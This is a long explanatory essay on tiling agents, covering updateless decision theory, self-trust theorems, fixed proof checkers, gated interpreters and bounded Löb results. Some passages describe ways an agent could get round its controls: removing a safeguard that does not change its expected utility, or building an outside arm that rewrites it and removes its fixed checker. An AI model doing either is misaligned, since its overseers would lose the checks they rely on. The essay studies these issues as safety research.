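Demski and colleagues also apply the definition to people. We can trust an AI system if we would have no reason to want its decisions to be different. An AI system that trusted its overseers in this sense would not want to interfere if they decided to alter it or shut it down.

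### Deciding as if in advance

Many decision rules fail this test. In a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin lands heads.

An agent that updates on the coin's result and then maximises expected utility keeps its $10, since paying now gains it nothing. But before the flip, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so the same agent would have wanted to modify itself to pay. It doesn't trust its later self, even though its goal and its beliefs about Omega stay the same throughout.

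Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), also from 2009, avoids the conflict. The agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, so it pays. UDT has two versions. Let u be the agent's utility, let a policy be a rule that assigns an action to every observation, and let E be the expectation under the agent's prior probabilities.

- UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the action a with the highest E(u | I take a on observing o).
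- UDT 1.1: follow the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. It forgets the first press before making the second, but it always knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green both times. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability q, whatever it does now, then red has an expected payoff of 5q dollars and green has one of 10(1 − q) dollars, so it presses red whenever q is above two thirds.

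### Two short theorems

In the model that Demski and colleagues use, a self-modifying action forces particular choices in other situations. Each such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. We can turn any policy π into its effective policy, eff(π), by replacing each self-modifying action with its twin and writing the choices it would have forced directly into the policy, which keeps the outward behaviour the same.

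The theorems assume policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, a world may punish agents for walking east, which any agent can avoid, but not for being written in C++. Without such an assumption, the environment could reward agents for abandoning their decision rule. Omega's game is still allowed. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a problem is fair to an updateless agent if the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any possible input, including inputs it never receives.

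Under policy fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. To prove this, let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by fairness. So for every policy that modifies the agent, there is an equally good one that doesn't.

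The word "strictly" leaves room for ties. The agent may still remove a safeguard that makes no difference to its expected utility.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. A capable agent also couldn't work this way, because with two possible actions and the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ black-and-white images mentioned earlier as observations, it would have to compare 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time while uncertain about its other choices, which fits the Vingean principle better.

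For UDT 1.0, they add an assumption called policy coordination. Let π* be the policy the agent actually follows. Under this assumption, if a policy π is at least as good as π* overall, then for every observation the agent must judge π's action to be at least as good as π*'s. The button example can violate this. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but an agent that expects its other press to be red judges green to be worse.

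With both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that after some observation o, the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Then π* contains a self-modifying action at o.
2. By fairness, eff(π*) is as good as π* overall.
3. By coordination, the agent judges the action that eff(π*) takes at o to be at least as good as the one that π* takes.
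4. But eff(π*) takes an ordinary action at o, which contradicts line 1.

Demski and colleagues don't think this is much better. The agent's trust in itself should come from how it makes decisions, but here it comes from what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

### Faith in an unknown choice

In the third theorem, the agent can reason about its own decision rule. The theorem covers only self-modifications that force one action in one other situation, where that action is not itself a self-modification.

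Suppose the warehouse robot chooses an action in the morning and a route at noon. Let w(a, b) be its expected utility if it takes action a in the morning and route b at noon, and let V be the highest value of w(a, b) over all pairs of ordinary actions. In the morning, the robot could also rewire itself so that it will take a particular route at noon. The theorem needs four further assumptions, here applied to the robot:

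- Fine-grained fairness: taking action a while rewiring itself to take route b is worth w(a, b), the same as if the robot were going to take b anyway.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at noon, though it needn't know which route this will give.
- Action coordination: the robot is certain that the route UDT 1.0 selects at noon is the route in the best pair.
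- Faith in Joint Argmax: the robot expects at least V from a suitable morning action followed by "whichever route belongs to the best pair", even if it doesn't know which route that is.

"Argmax" means the option that achieves a maximum. By fine-grained fairness, any rewiring is worth w(a, b) for some a and b, so it is worth at most V. By Faith in Joint Argmax, some ordinary morning action is worth at least V if the robot goes on to take the route in the best pair. By the other two assumptions, the robot is already certain that it will take that route. So the ordinary action is worth at least V, and no rewiring is worth more.

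This meets the Vingean principle in one respect, since the robot relies on a general description of its later choice. But the robot can lack the required trust in that choice simply because its calculations are incomplete. Suppose there are a thousand routes, and the robot has worked out that route 617 is worth 100. It hasn't compared all the routes, and it expects the one its noon calculation selects to be worth about 80, so it prefers to wire in route 617 now. If the noon calculation would have selected route 617 anyway, the rewiring gains nothing, and the robot wants it only because it underrates its later choice.

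### How much the assumption contains

Given the other assumptions, Faith in Joint Argmax is equivalent to the claim that the best ordinary morning action is worth at least V. The theorem's conclusion is that no rewiring beats the best ordinary morning action. If the robot can combine every morning action with a rewiring for every route, one of these combinations is worth exactly V, so the conclusion also implies that the best ordinary action is worth at least V. The assumption and the conclusion are therefore equivalent in this example.

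The assumption is also a strong condition on the robot's beliefs. If its expectations are coherent, the value of a morning action is the average of w(a, b) over the routes it might take at noon, weighted by their probabilities. None of these values is above V, so the average can reach V only if every route with a positive probability is worth exactly V. The robot must therefore be certain how good its route will be, even if it is unsure which route it will take. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call this requirement almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

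Agents with limited computing time don't have fully coherent expectations, so they could also satisfy the assumption by overrating themselves. If the robot expects 120 from its noon choice, it will leave its rule alone, even if the route it selects is worth 60 and it could have wired in route 617. An agent's refusal to modify itself is therefore weak evidence that its decision rule is good.

Faith in Joint Argmax assures the agent that what its later self judges best really is good. The soundness schema played the same role for agents that use proofs. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this assumption, because the theorem's counterpart for probabilities is false, but the agent still needs some reason to accept the assumption.

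The theorem also covers only a very narrow kind of self-modification, one that forces a particular action. A better planning routine changes a robot's choices in many situations, and its main benefit may be that it finds good routes sooner, which the model can't represent. Demski and colleagues expect that a later theorem could relax this restriction, but not entirely. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

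### The trouble with an early prior

Demski and colleagues turn to logical induction to replace faith with something learned. Logical induction fits badly with UDT, because UDT acts on the agent's prior and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An updateless agent that relied on those prices could go on making arbitrary commitments long after its beliefs had improved. In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski calls the need to supply a prior a real drawback of UDT. Rival theories that use the agent's current beliefs don't need one.

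A variant of Omega's game suggests how an updateless agent might still learn. The coin is now biased, every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees some practice flips. Suppose that on tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice flips. The agent should then use those flips to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11, where the expected loss from paying $10 equals the expected gain from receiving $100. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice, the agent should ignore the flips and always pay, because the coin is fair on average.

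An updateless agent uses evidence unless it has a good reason not to. Demski and colleagues want it to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, which would limit the damage from a bad prior. They conjecture, but don't prove, that some extra conditions on logical inductors would achieve this and lead to a better tiling theorem. It is also unclear what should count as an observation when an agent changes its mind just by thinking for longer. They propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs.

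### When the faith is only approximate

Ed, a mathematics PhD student who works on alignment, addresses the problem in a later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. The note proves that if the robot's expectation for the route in the best pair falls short of V by at most ε, then no rewiring looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The proof uses the faith assumption only once, and no other step magnifies the error. For example, if the robot underrates its noon self by 2 points, it will never expect a rewiring to beat the best ordinary action by more than 2 points.

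A fixed error would still leave the robot with a standing reason to rewire itself, so Ed considers an agent that faces the same choices again and again. It tests hypotheses such as "this pair of actions earns at least 90" and follows those that keep their promises. Let εₜ be the amount by which the pair it chooses in round t falls short of the best pair. Ed proves that the average shortfall disappears:

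(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)/T → 0 as T grows.

An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making serious mistakes. For example, an agent that fails badly in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on fails only seven times in the first million rounds.

The agent must also learn that its rule selects the action in the best pair, and that it follows its rule. Errors about these two facts add to ε. Ed shows that these errors also disappear on average if the agent's estimates track the rewards it receives and its beliefs about which actions are better are well calibrated. But the proof also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another.

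The note gives an example of what can happen otherwise. Action A is worth 0.9 if the agent later chooses well and 0.2 if it chooses badly, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1, so A is better either way. But if the agent believes it will choose badly after A and well after B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B.

Ed gives two ways to drop the independence assumption. In one, the agent restricts itself to cases where its chosen action is best whatever it does later, a condition it can check itself. The theorem then holds within these cases, though the best policy overall may lie outside them.

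Alternatively, the agent can commit itself to trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It then learns the value of each pair directly, and the theorem needs no assumptions about how these values are related. The agent doesn't have to try any irreversible rewiring, because by fine-grained fairness it can learn the value of a rewiring from the corresponding pair of ordinary actions. However, ordinary actions can be irreversible too. The proof assumes that the average reward for each pair stays constant, which would be false if, for example, a warehouse robot burned down the warehouse while exploring.

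### Other successors and other minds

All these theorems treat self-modification as a separate class of actions that always work as intended. Demski relaxed this assumption in a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025), in which the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its later computation. For example, a robot that only meant to charge its battery might cause a power surge that damaged its planning routine. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the paper grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that separate instances of a UDT agent might communicate. Demski's *understanding trust project update* (January 2026) describes the result as an incremental improvement.

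Ed's theorems still depend on the agent and its modified successor sharing one set of beliefs. If the successor learned on its own, its beliefs would differ, and a central step of the proof would have to be redone. Ed suggests that the agent, without predicting what its successor will do, might pass on a list of the questions on which the successor's beliefs have to be reliable, along with a commitment to keep them reliable.

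Demski takes up a similar problem in a project description on the *Abram Demski* page of the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He proposes to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other. The project sets updateless reasoning aside and lets both inductors act on their current beliefs.

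## Can a fixed checker make self-modification safe?

All the designs so far require an agent to judge its successor's reasoning. A simpler proposal is to keep the proof checker fixed and let everything else change. This can preserve a chosen safety property through any number of rewrites without running into the Löbian obstacle, because only the designers have to trust the checker's theory. But the agent can then never adopt a stronger theory, and the designers have to distinguish changing the agent from acting on the world.

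### One rule for actions, another for rewrites

Let T be the checker's theory. The agent follows two rules:

- It takes an outside action b only with a proof in T that b is safe.
- It installs a new version of itself only with a proof in T that the new version follows both of these rules.

The second rule refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. The lemma gives a property Keeps(v) that holds exactly when v takes an outside action b only if □Safe(b) and installs a version w only if □Keeps(w).

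To approve v, the parent must prove Keeps(v), which it can do by reading v's code. It never needs the step from □Safe(b) to Safe(b), because the second rule doesn't require a proof that v's actions will be safe. The designers take that step from outside. If T is sound, the parent's proof of Keeps(v) is correct, so v installs only versions that follow the rules, and the same holds for every later version. All of them therefore take only safe actions. They all use the same theory, and the chain can go on forever. Payor's toy problem, in which a good program accepts only provably good successors, has the same structure.

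The designers can go further and put the checker in memory that no version of the agent can write to. If every outside action has to pass through this checker, the agent doesn't have to prove anything about a rewrite.

Neither arrangement lets the agent adopt a new axiom, however useful. Under the two rules, it could still install a faster checker if T proves that the new one accepts only proofs the old one would accept. This condition only compares two pieces of code, so whether the proofs' conclusions are true doesn't matter.

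The two rules also help less when an action's value depends on what the agent does later, because the agent then has to trust its later proofs. For example, a warehouse robot needs this trust when it charges its battery. A condition such as "this action doesn't overwrite the register" doesn't require it, because the condition concerns only the action itself.

Some researchers would accept these limits. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, thinks the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would be more excited about research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, below which the AI could still become very powerful. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that something always has to stay fixed, at least while a change is under way. Perrier also cites an observation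 that anyone building a Gödel machine would have to choose between an endless series of evaluators and simply declaring one part fixed.

### A machine that rewrites the agent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that an agent can get around a separate rule for self-modification by building an outside machine that rewrites the agent. The agent can then make the change under whichever rule is looser, the one for self-modification or the one for its other actions.

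Suppose the warehouse robot plans to build a mechanical arm that will install a new program in the robot. If the designers treat this as self-modification, the robot only has to prove that the new program follows the two rules. It doesn't have to prove anything about the arm, even if it builds the arm out of the warehouse's fire doors.

If the designers treat building the arm as an outside action, the robot has to prove that it is safe. That closes the first loophole, but the rule for outside actions doesn't require the robot to keep its checker. The robot might prove that it is safe to build an arm that replaces all of its code, including the checker, with a simple program that only stacks pallets. If T is sound and "safe" means what the designers intended, no harm follows. But designers often want a fixed checker because they aren't sure they have defined "safe" correctly, and this robot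 can remove the checker if it proves that doing so meets their definition.

The objection is weaker against a program that can affect the world only through an interpreter, the program that runs it. The designers can define self-modification as writing to a particular area of memory, and the interpreter can enforce the definition. The objection is stronger against a robot with arms or a program with access to other computers. Even with a strict boundary, the robot may, oddly, turn itself into a version that it could not build as a second robot. The second robot is part of the outside world, so the first must prove that the second robot's actions will be safe, which requires trust in T.

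### An interpreter that admits only proven changes

Amin has built a small system of the enclosed kind, a tower of interpreters in which level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, level 2 runs level 1, and so on. The design follows Black, a tower that Asai, Matsuoka and Yonezawa described in 1996. Amin explains in the notes to *lean-grey* that the parts of Black's interpreters are ordinary data that programs can inspect and change. The tower has no top because the system creates each level only when a program needs it.

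In this language, the operation comes first, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. A rule called base-apply determines what happens when a program applies the first item to the rest. In (2 3 4), the number 2 is where the operation should be, so the original rule gives no result.

A program may replace base-apply only with a "conservative extension", a rule that gives the same result as the old one wherever the old one gives a result. Whoever proposes the change must prove this in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks proofs.

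One proposal is to treat a number in first position as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The proof has two cases. If the first item is a number, the old rule gave no result, so there is nothing to preserve. Otherwise, the new rule passes the call to the old one. The gate, which admits or refuses changes to the system, admits this proposal.

Another proposal is to double every numerical result. This would turn (+ 1 2) from 3 into 6, so no proof of conservative extension exists and the gate refuses the change. Amin's *lean-emerald*, a shorter version of the system, shows what happens with and without the gate:

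| Rule in force | (2 3 4) | (+ 1 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no result | 3 |
| Multiplication added | 24 | 3 |
| Multiplication and doubling added, with no gate | 48 | 6 |

In the shorter version, the gate looks up each proposed change in a list of approval records. Creating a record requires a proof that Lean has checked. If the list is empty, the gate rejects every change, including multiplication.

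Amin has also proved in Lean that the guarantee holds after repeated changes. If a program doesn't itself alter the interpreter and returns a value on the original tower, it returns the same value after any series of approved changes.

This theorem doesn't need the soundness schema because it covers changes that are in fact conservative extensions, whereas a parent that reasons in T needs a claim about everything T can prove. The kernel separately checks that each approved change is a conservative extension. People who trust the kernel combine the two results, so the interpreter never has to reason about whether Lean is sound.

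Preserving old results is only one kind of safety. The condition doesn't restrict calls that used to fail, so a program that once stopped with an error at (2 3 4) now gets 24 and continues to its next line, which might do something harmful. The condition also rules out some improvements. If the original interpreter added two numbers wrongly, the gate would reject the correction.

### Gates above gates

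Each gate follows a policy stored at the level above, and a program can change that policy only through the next gate up. This resembles the hierarchy of theories T+n, in which each theory proves that the one below is consistent.

T+1 is a stronger theory than T, but every gate in Amin's tower relies on the same Lean kernel, so going up a level adds no logical strength. The shared kernel also means that changes don't use up levels. An agent that starts at T+7 runs out of rewrites after seven, while a program in the tower can change base-apply any number of times through the same gate.

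The kernel is outside the tower, and no gate can admit a change to it. The obstacle would return if the designers tried to bring it inside. Suppose a program proposed accepting any change that Lean's theory proves to be a conservative extension. To show that this policy admits only conservative extensions, the gate above would have to prove that Lean's theory is right about all of them, and by Löb's theorem it can't prove that in the same theory. Amin lists as open questions the proof theory of such repeated reflection and which combinations of system and gate can never work.

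### What AI can now prove about software

A checker that requires proofs was of little practical use when each proof took experts years, but AI has made proofs much faster to write. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote it largely autonomously in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

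Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes applying the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody could read that much, but a proof checker can check it all and, as Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction*, make the model try again whenever a proof is invalid.

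The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs cover 239 of the entry points that these tests use to call the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code).

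These guarantees depend on a specification and a model of the machine. The specification covers only crashes, so a compression library that never crashed but returned the wrong file would satisfy it. Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move from writing proofs to stating what the software should do. Claude worked on compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But the proofs describe a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't cover a faulty chip or an operating system that behaves differently from the model.

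A self-modifying agent with a fixed checker could use this ability to prove that a new version keeps the checker, which is also a claim about a particular piece of code. Claude could verify the libraries without proving any theory sound because they are fixed programs that don't act on proofs of their own.

### Rice's theorem and the builder's choice

A common argument against verified AI starts from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on the program's input and output and some programs have it while others don't.

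The proof reduces the halting problem to deciding the property. Assume that a program that never gives any output lacks the property (if it has the property, the argument works the other way round), and let g be a program that has it. Given any program m and input w, we can build a new program that runs m on w, discards the result, and then runs g. The new program has the property exactly when m stops on w, so an algorithm that decides the property would also solve the halting problem.

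Similarly, in the register example, a program that runs m and then overwrites the register is safe exactly when m never stops.

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but a builder can still choose programs that can be verified. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it approves a program, and the builder can rewrite a program until the checker approves it.

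For some properties, the builder loses no useful behaviour this way. Any program p can be run under a monitor that inspects each instruction and stops p just before it would overwrite the register. T can prove that the combination is safe, whatever p is. If p is already safe, the monitor never interferes and the output is the same. So every safe program has an equivalent that the checker can approve, though the equivalent runs more slowly. This works because the monitor can detect an attempt to overwrite the register as it happens, which isn't possible for every kind of harm.

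When the property to be proved is stopping on every input, the builder does lose some programs that have it. Let f₁, f₂, f₃, … be all the programs that T proves to stop on every input, and let d be the program that takes n, runs fₙ on n and adds 1 to the result. If T is sound, d always stops. But d and fₙ give different outputs on n, so no program on the list is equivalent to d. The builder therefore cannot rewrite d as an equivalent program that T can prove to stop on every input.

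### A claimed limit on self-improvement

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. An alignment property P is a set of behaviours that count as safe. A transition operator Φ is a program that takes the code of any system and returns the code of its next version. The theorem has three conditions:

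- Systems that behave alike have next versions that behave alike.
- At least one safe system has an unsafe next version.
- A system that never gives any output is unsafe, and so is its next version.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next step preserves its status as safe or unsafe. By the first condition, preserving this status is a property of the system's behaviour. The silent system has this property and the system from the second condition lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

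This theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws the much stronger conclusion that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe will stay safe after its next step. On this view, a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

The paper's own example contradicts this. In it, a system is safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ produces a next version that responds to no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that the current system is safe also knows that the next step will make it unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the current system is safe.

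For some other operators, the next step is undecidable. Suppose the next version treats the old system's output for 0 as the number of a program, and gives no output for input y if that program stops within y steps. Whether the next version responds to every input then depends on whether that program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general.

But a builder doesn't have to use such an operator. If each version returns the previous version's output plus 1, the system's behaviour changes at every step, but every version of a safe system still gives an output for every input. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but adds that this restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. Amin's gate also restricts changes, but it allows any change with the required proof, so the set of permitted changes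 is infinite.

The paper also argues that a checker can be fooled forever if it tests each version of a system on finitely many inputs and approves whenever the results are correct. Each version can behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on the rest. This result is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, and the reply about Rice's theorem doesn't affect it. But Gumbau Mezquita mistakenly extends it to every checker that finishes in finite time. A checker that reads a program's code can sometimes cover all inputs at once, for example with a short proof that the program always returns 0.

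Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding AI supervisors doesn't help, because each supervisor would have to be as expressive as the system below it and would modify itself too. A fixed proof checker doesn't modify itself, and it can be far simpler than the systems it checks because it only has to follow each step of a proof. The series of supervisors can therefore end with a small program that people have to trust.

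### A program that runs whatever the checker approves

A second impossibility result is harder to avoid. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider an AI system A that answers questions and may reply "don't know". They use three definitions:

- A is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts A if they all assume that it is accurate.
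- A reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, A has some chance of solving it too.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. In the main case, A has to judge whether programs stop on every input. They construct a program G that takes a program P and a supposed record of A's computation. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with A approving P. If so, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise G stops at once.

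If A is accurate, every program that G runs will stop, so G always stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof. But A can never approve G. If it did, there would be a genuine record R of the approval. Given G and R as input, G would run itself on that same input and return a result different from its own, which is impossible.

People can prove that G stops only because they assume that A is accurate. This is not a special human ability, despite the term "human level". A may be able to prove the conditional claim "if A is accurate, G stops", and a second machine that assumed A's accuracy could also conclude that G stops. Panigrahy and Sharan note that an improved system A′ could handle G, but would then face a new version of G built from A′. The theories T and T+1 are related in the same way.

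Although a builder would have no reason to write G, the reply from Rice's theorem doesn't apply here, because a self-modifying agent needs most of what G does. Let U be G without the final step of adding 1, so that U runs P when A has approved it and returns P's own result. A successor that relies on A's approvals has to do something similar. If A approved U and could verify that adding 1 to a program's result doesn't affect whether it stops, A would also approve "U plus 1", which is a version of G. An accurate A that can verify this therefore cannot approve U, and the builder can't avoid U without giving up the plan of letting successors act on A's approvals.

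Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to other properties of a program's behaviour, including whether it ever enters a harmful state. If the machine can recognise harmful states in advance, a builder can address this version by having A approve any program that runs under a monitor.

They also consider a system that answers at random and only has to be roughly calibrated. If it answers "halts" with a probability above zero, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of that probability. Their counterexample is a program that repeatedly samples the system's answers about that program. It loops forever if "halts" seems to come up more than half the time and stops otherwise. Any probability above zero would then be badly wrong, so a calibrated system never answers "halts" for this program, although the program halts at least 99 percent of the time.

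A deadline doesn't remove the problem either. For any number N, there is a program that runs A to check whether the program itself will still be running after N steps, and stops if A outputs yes. If A output yes with a few steps to spare, the program would stop before the deadline, making the output wrong. An accurate A therefore can't output yes early, and the program is still running after N steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, while A would need about N steps, roughly as long as running the program takes.

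## Does the obstacle matter for finite machines and for AI as it is built?

Real computers have limited memory and running time, so for them the obstacle becomes a matter of how long the proofs are. A parent can prove that its successor's proofs are trustworthy up to a given length, but the higher that limit, the longer the parent's own proof has to be. Developers of today's AI don't meet the obstacle, because they test each new system and don't require the old one to prove anything about it. Since 2013, researchers have disagreed about whether testing would be good enough for an AI that rewrites itself many times.

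### A universe with finitely many bits

PA is about infinitely many numbers, and Turing's proof about halting assumes a computer with unlimited memory. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard proposed leaving infinite sets out of the theory of AI. He cites a physics estimate that the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits of information. An agent in such a universe can meet only finitely many environments and run only finitely many programs. Hibbard also limits the length of the agent's history and rounds probabilities and utilities to a finite set of values.

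Under these limits, halting is decidable. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has been in some state twice and will loop forever. Claims about every program are decidable too, because only finitely many programs fit, and "every program is safe" is equivalent to a finite list of claims about individual programs. Hibbard concludes that the theory of these finite objects is consistent, complete and decidable. An agent that reasoned in it instead of PA would avoid Löb's theorem, which requires a theory with enough arithmetic.

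The argument is right about what could be settled in principle, but no agent inside the universe could carry out the method. A machine with only 50 bytes of memory has 2⁴⁰⁰ states, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, which is more than the number of bits in Hibbard's universe. A computer that went through a billion billion states each second would need more than 10⁹⁴ years to go through them all.

Turing's argument also has a finite version. Suppose a checker H needs m bits of memory and correctly decides halting for every program that fits into slightly more than m bits. A program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts fits into that space, so H must judge it correctly, but H's prediction is wrong. This contradiction shows that a checker needs about as much memory as the largest programs it can always judge. A parent therefore cannot correctly decide halting for every successor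 with much more memory than its own.

Hibbard himself points out that the computation needed to find the best model of the environment grows exponentially with the length of the agent's history. He adds that an agent can't use its present resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones, and that the environment keeps changing while it tries. This difficulty underlies the Vingean principle, and it remains when everything is finite.

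His remedy is to let the agent learn from experience. It records how much utility followed its earlier actions and uses the record to predict how much will follow the action it is considering. He compares this to chess programs, whose ratings rise with search depth regularly enough to predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it. Such predictions extrapolate from past cases, so they are least reliable for a successor unlike anything the agent has tried.

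### Löb's theorem for short proofs

An agent that lacks the resources to check every case needs proofs instead, and so it needs a theory like PA. It can still limit the length of the proofs it accepts. The notation □ₖφ means that T has a proof of φ with at most k symbols.

For any particular k and φ, T proves □ₖφ → φ, even when φ is 0 = 1, because it can check every possible proof of up to k symbols. But with 50 different symbols and k = 1,000, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings to check.

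A parent would much rather have a single proof that covers every limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows why it can't. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length that grows fast enough. Then:

if T proves "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", there is a number k̂ for which T proves "for every k > k̂, p(k)".

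How fast f(k) must grow depends on how much longer a proof that a proof exists is than the proof itself. Critch expects the two lengths to be roughly proportional in practical systems. In that case f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, and f(k) = k is more than enough.

Suppose warehouse robots come in different models, and the verifier of model k can check proofs of up to k symbols. Let p(k) be the statement "for model k, setting fire to the warehouse is at least as good as standing still". If T had a single proof that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever model k's verifier accepts a proof of it, then T would also prove that setting the fire is at least as good as standing still for every model above k̂.

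The proof follows Löb's original one while keeping track of lengths. Critch picks a limit g(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k but slowly enough to leave room below f(k). The diagonal lemma then gives a formula ψ for which T proves

ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)).

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. For large k, T can combine this proof with a proof that it exists, and so get a proof of p(k) that still fits within f(k).
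2. By the assumption about T, p(k) then holds. So for large k, T proves □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k).
3. T has now proved ψ(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, T only has to write k down, which takes about log k symbols.
4. Once k is large enough, this fits within g(k). So □_g(k) ψ(k) is true, T can prove that it is, and p(k) follows.

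The number k̂ is the point from which all these proofs fit within their limits.

Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

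When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the two programs cooperate if their limit k is large enough. To see why, let p(k) be the statement "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find a suitable proof and cooperate. T can verify this for every k, so by the theorem p(k) is true once k is large enough. Each program's choice depends on the other's, so it might seem that both would reach the limit and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them gave both the right answer and a valid argument for it. FairBot always stops, so effects of this kind don't depend on an infinite search.

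Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since formalized this kind of game theory and its limits on proof length in Lean, so that a computer checks the results (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

### What trust costs a finite agent

Critch's theorem rules out a single proof that covers all limits, but a separate proof for each limit can be far shorter than an exhaustive search. In 1986 the logician Pavel Pudlák studied the length of the shortest proof in T of the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols". For theories such as PA, this length is at most a fixed power of n and at least some smaller power of n.

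This is enough for a limited version of the register example. Suppose the successor runs a program only if it has a proof in T, of at most a million symbols, that the program leaves the register alone for its first million steps. If one of these proofs were wrong, it would lead to a contradiction in T, as before. But that contradiction would have a proof of limited length, and T can prove that no contradiction has a proof that short. The parent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory, without predicting which programs the successor will run.

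The parent's trust in its successors may still run out. If its proof must always be longer than the longest proof it lets its successor use, the limit on proof length shrinks with each rewrite, much as the levels of T+n did.

It is also unclear how long the proofs need to be in practice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, includes this among the open problems he recommends to mathematicians. He asks how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of "if φ is provable, then φ" with k symbols, and how large k must be before two FairBots cooperate in a specific system. He writes that an explicit answer would turn Löb's argument from a proof that something is possible into a statement of the resources it requires.

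### A billion rewrites

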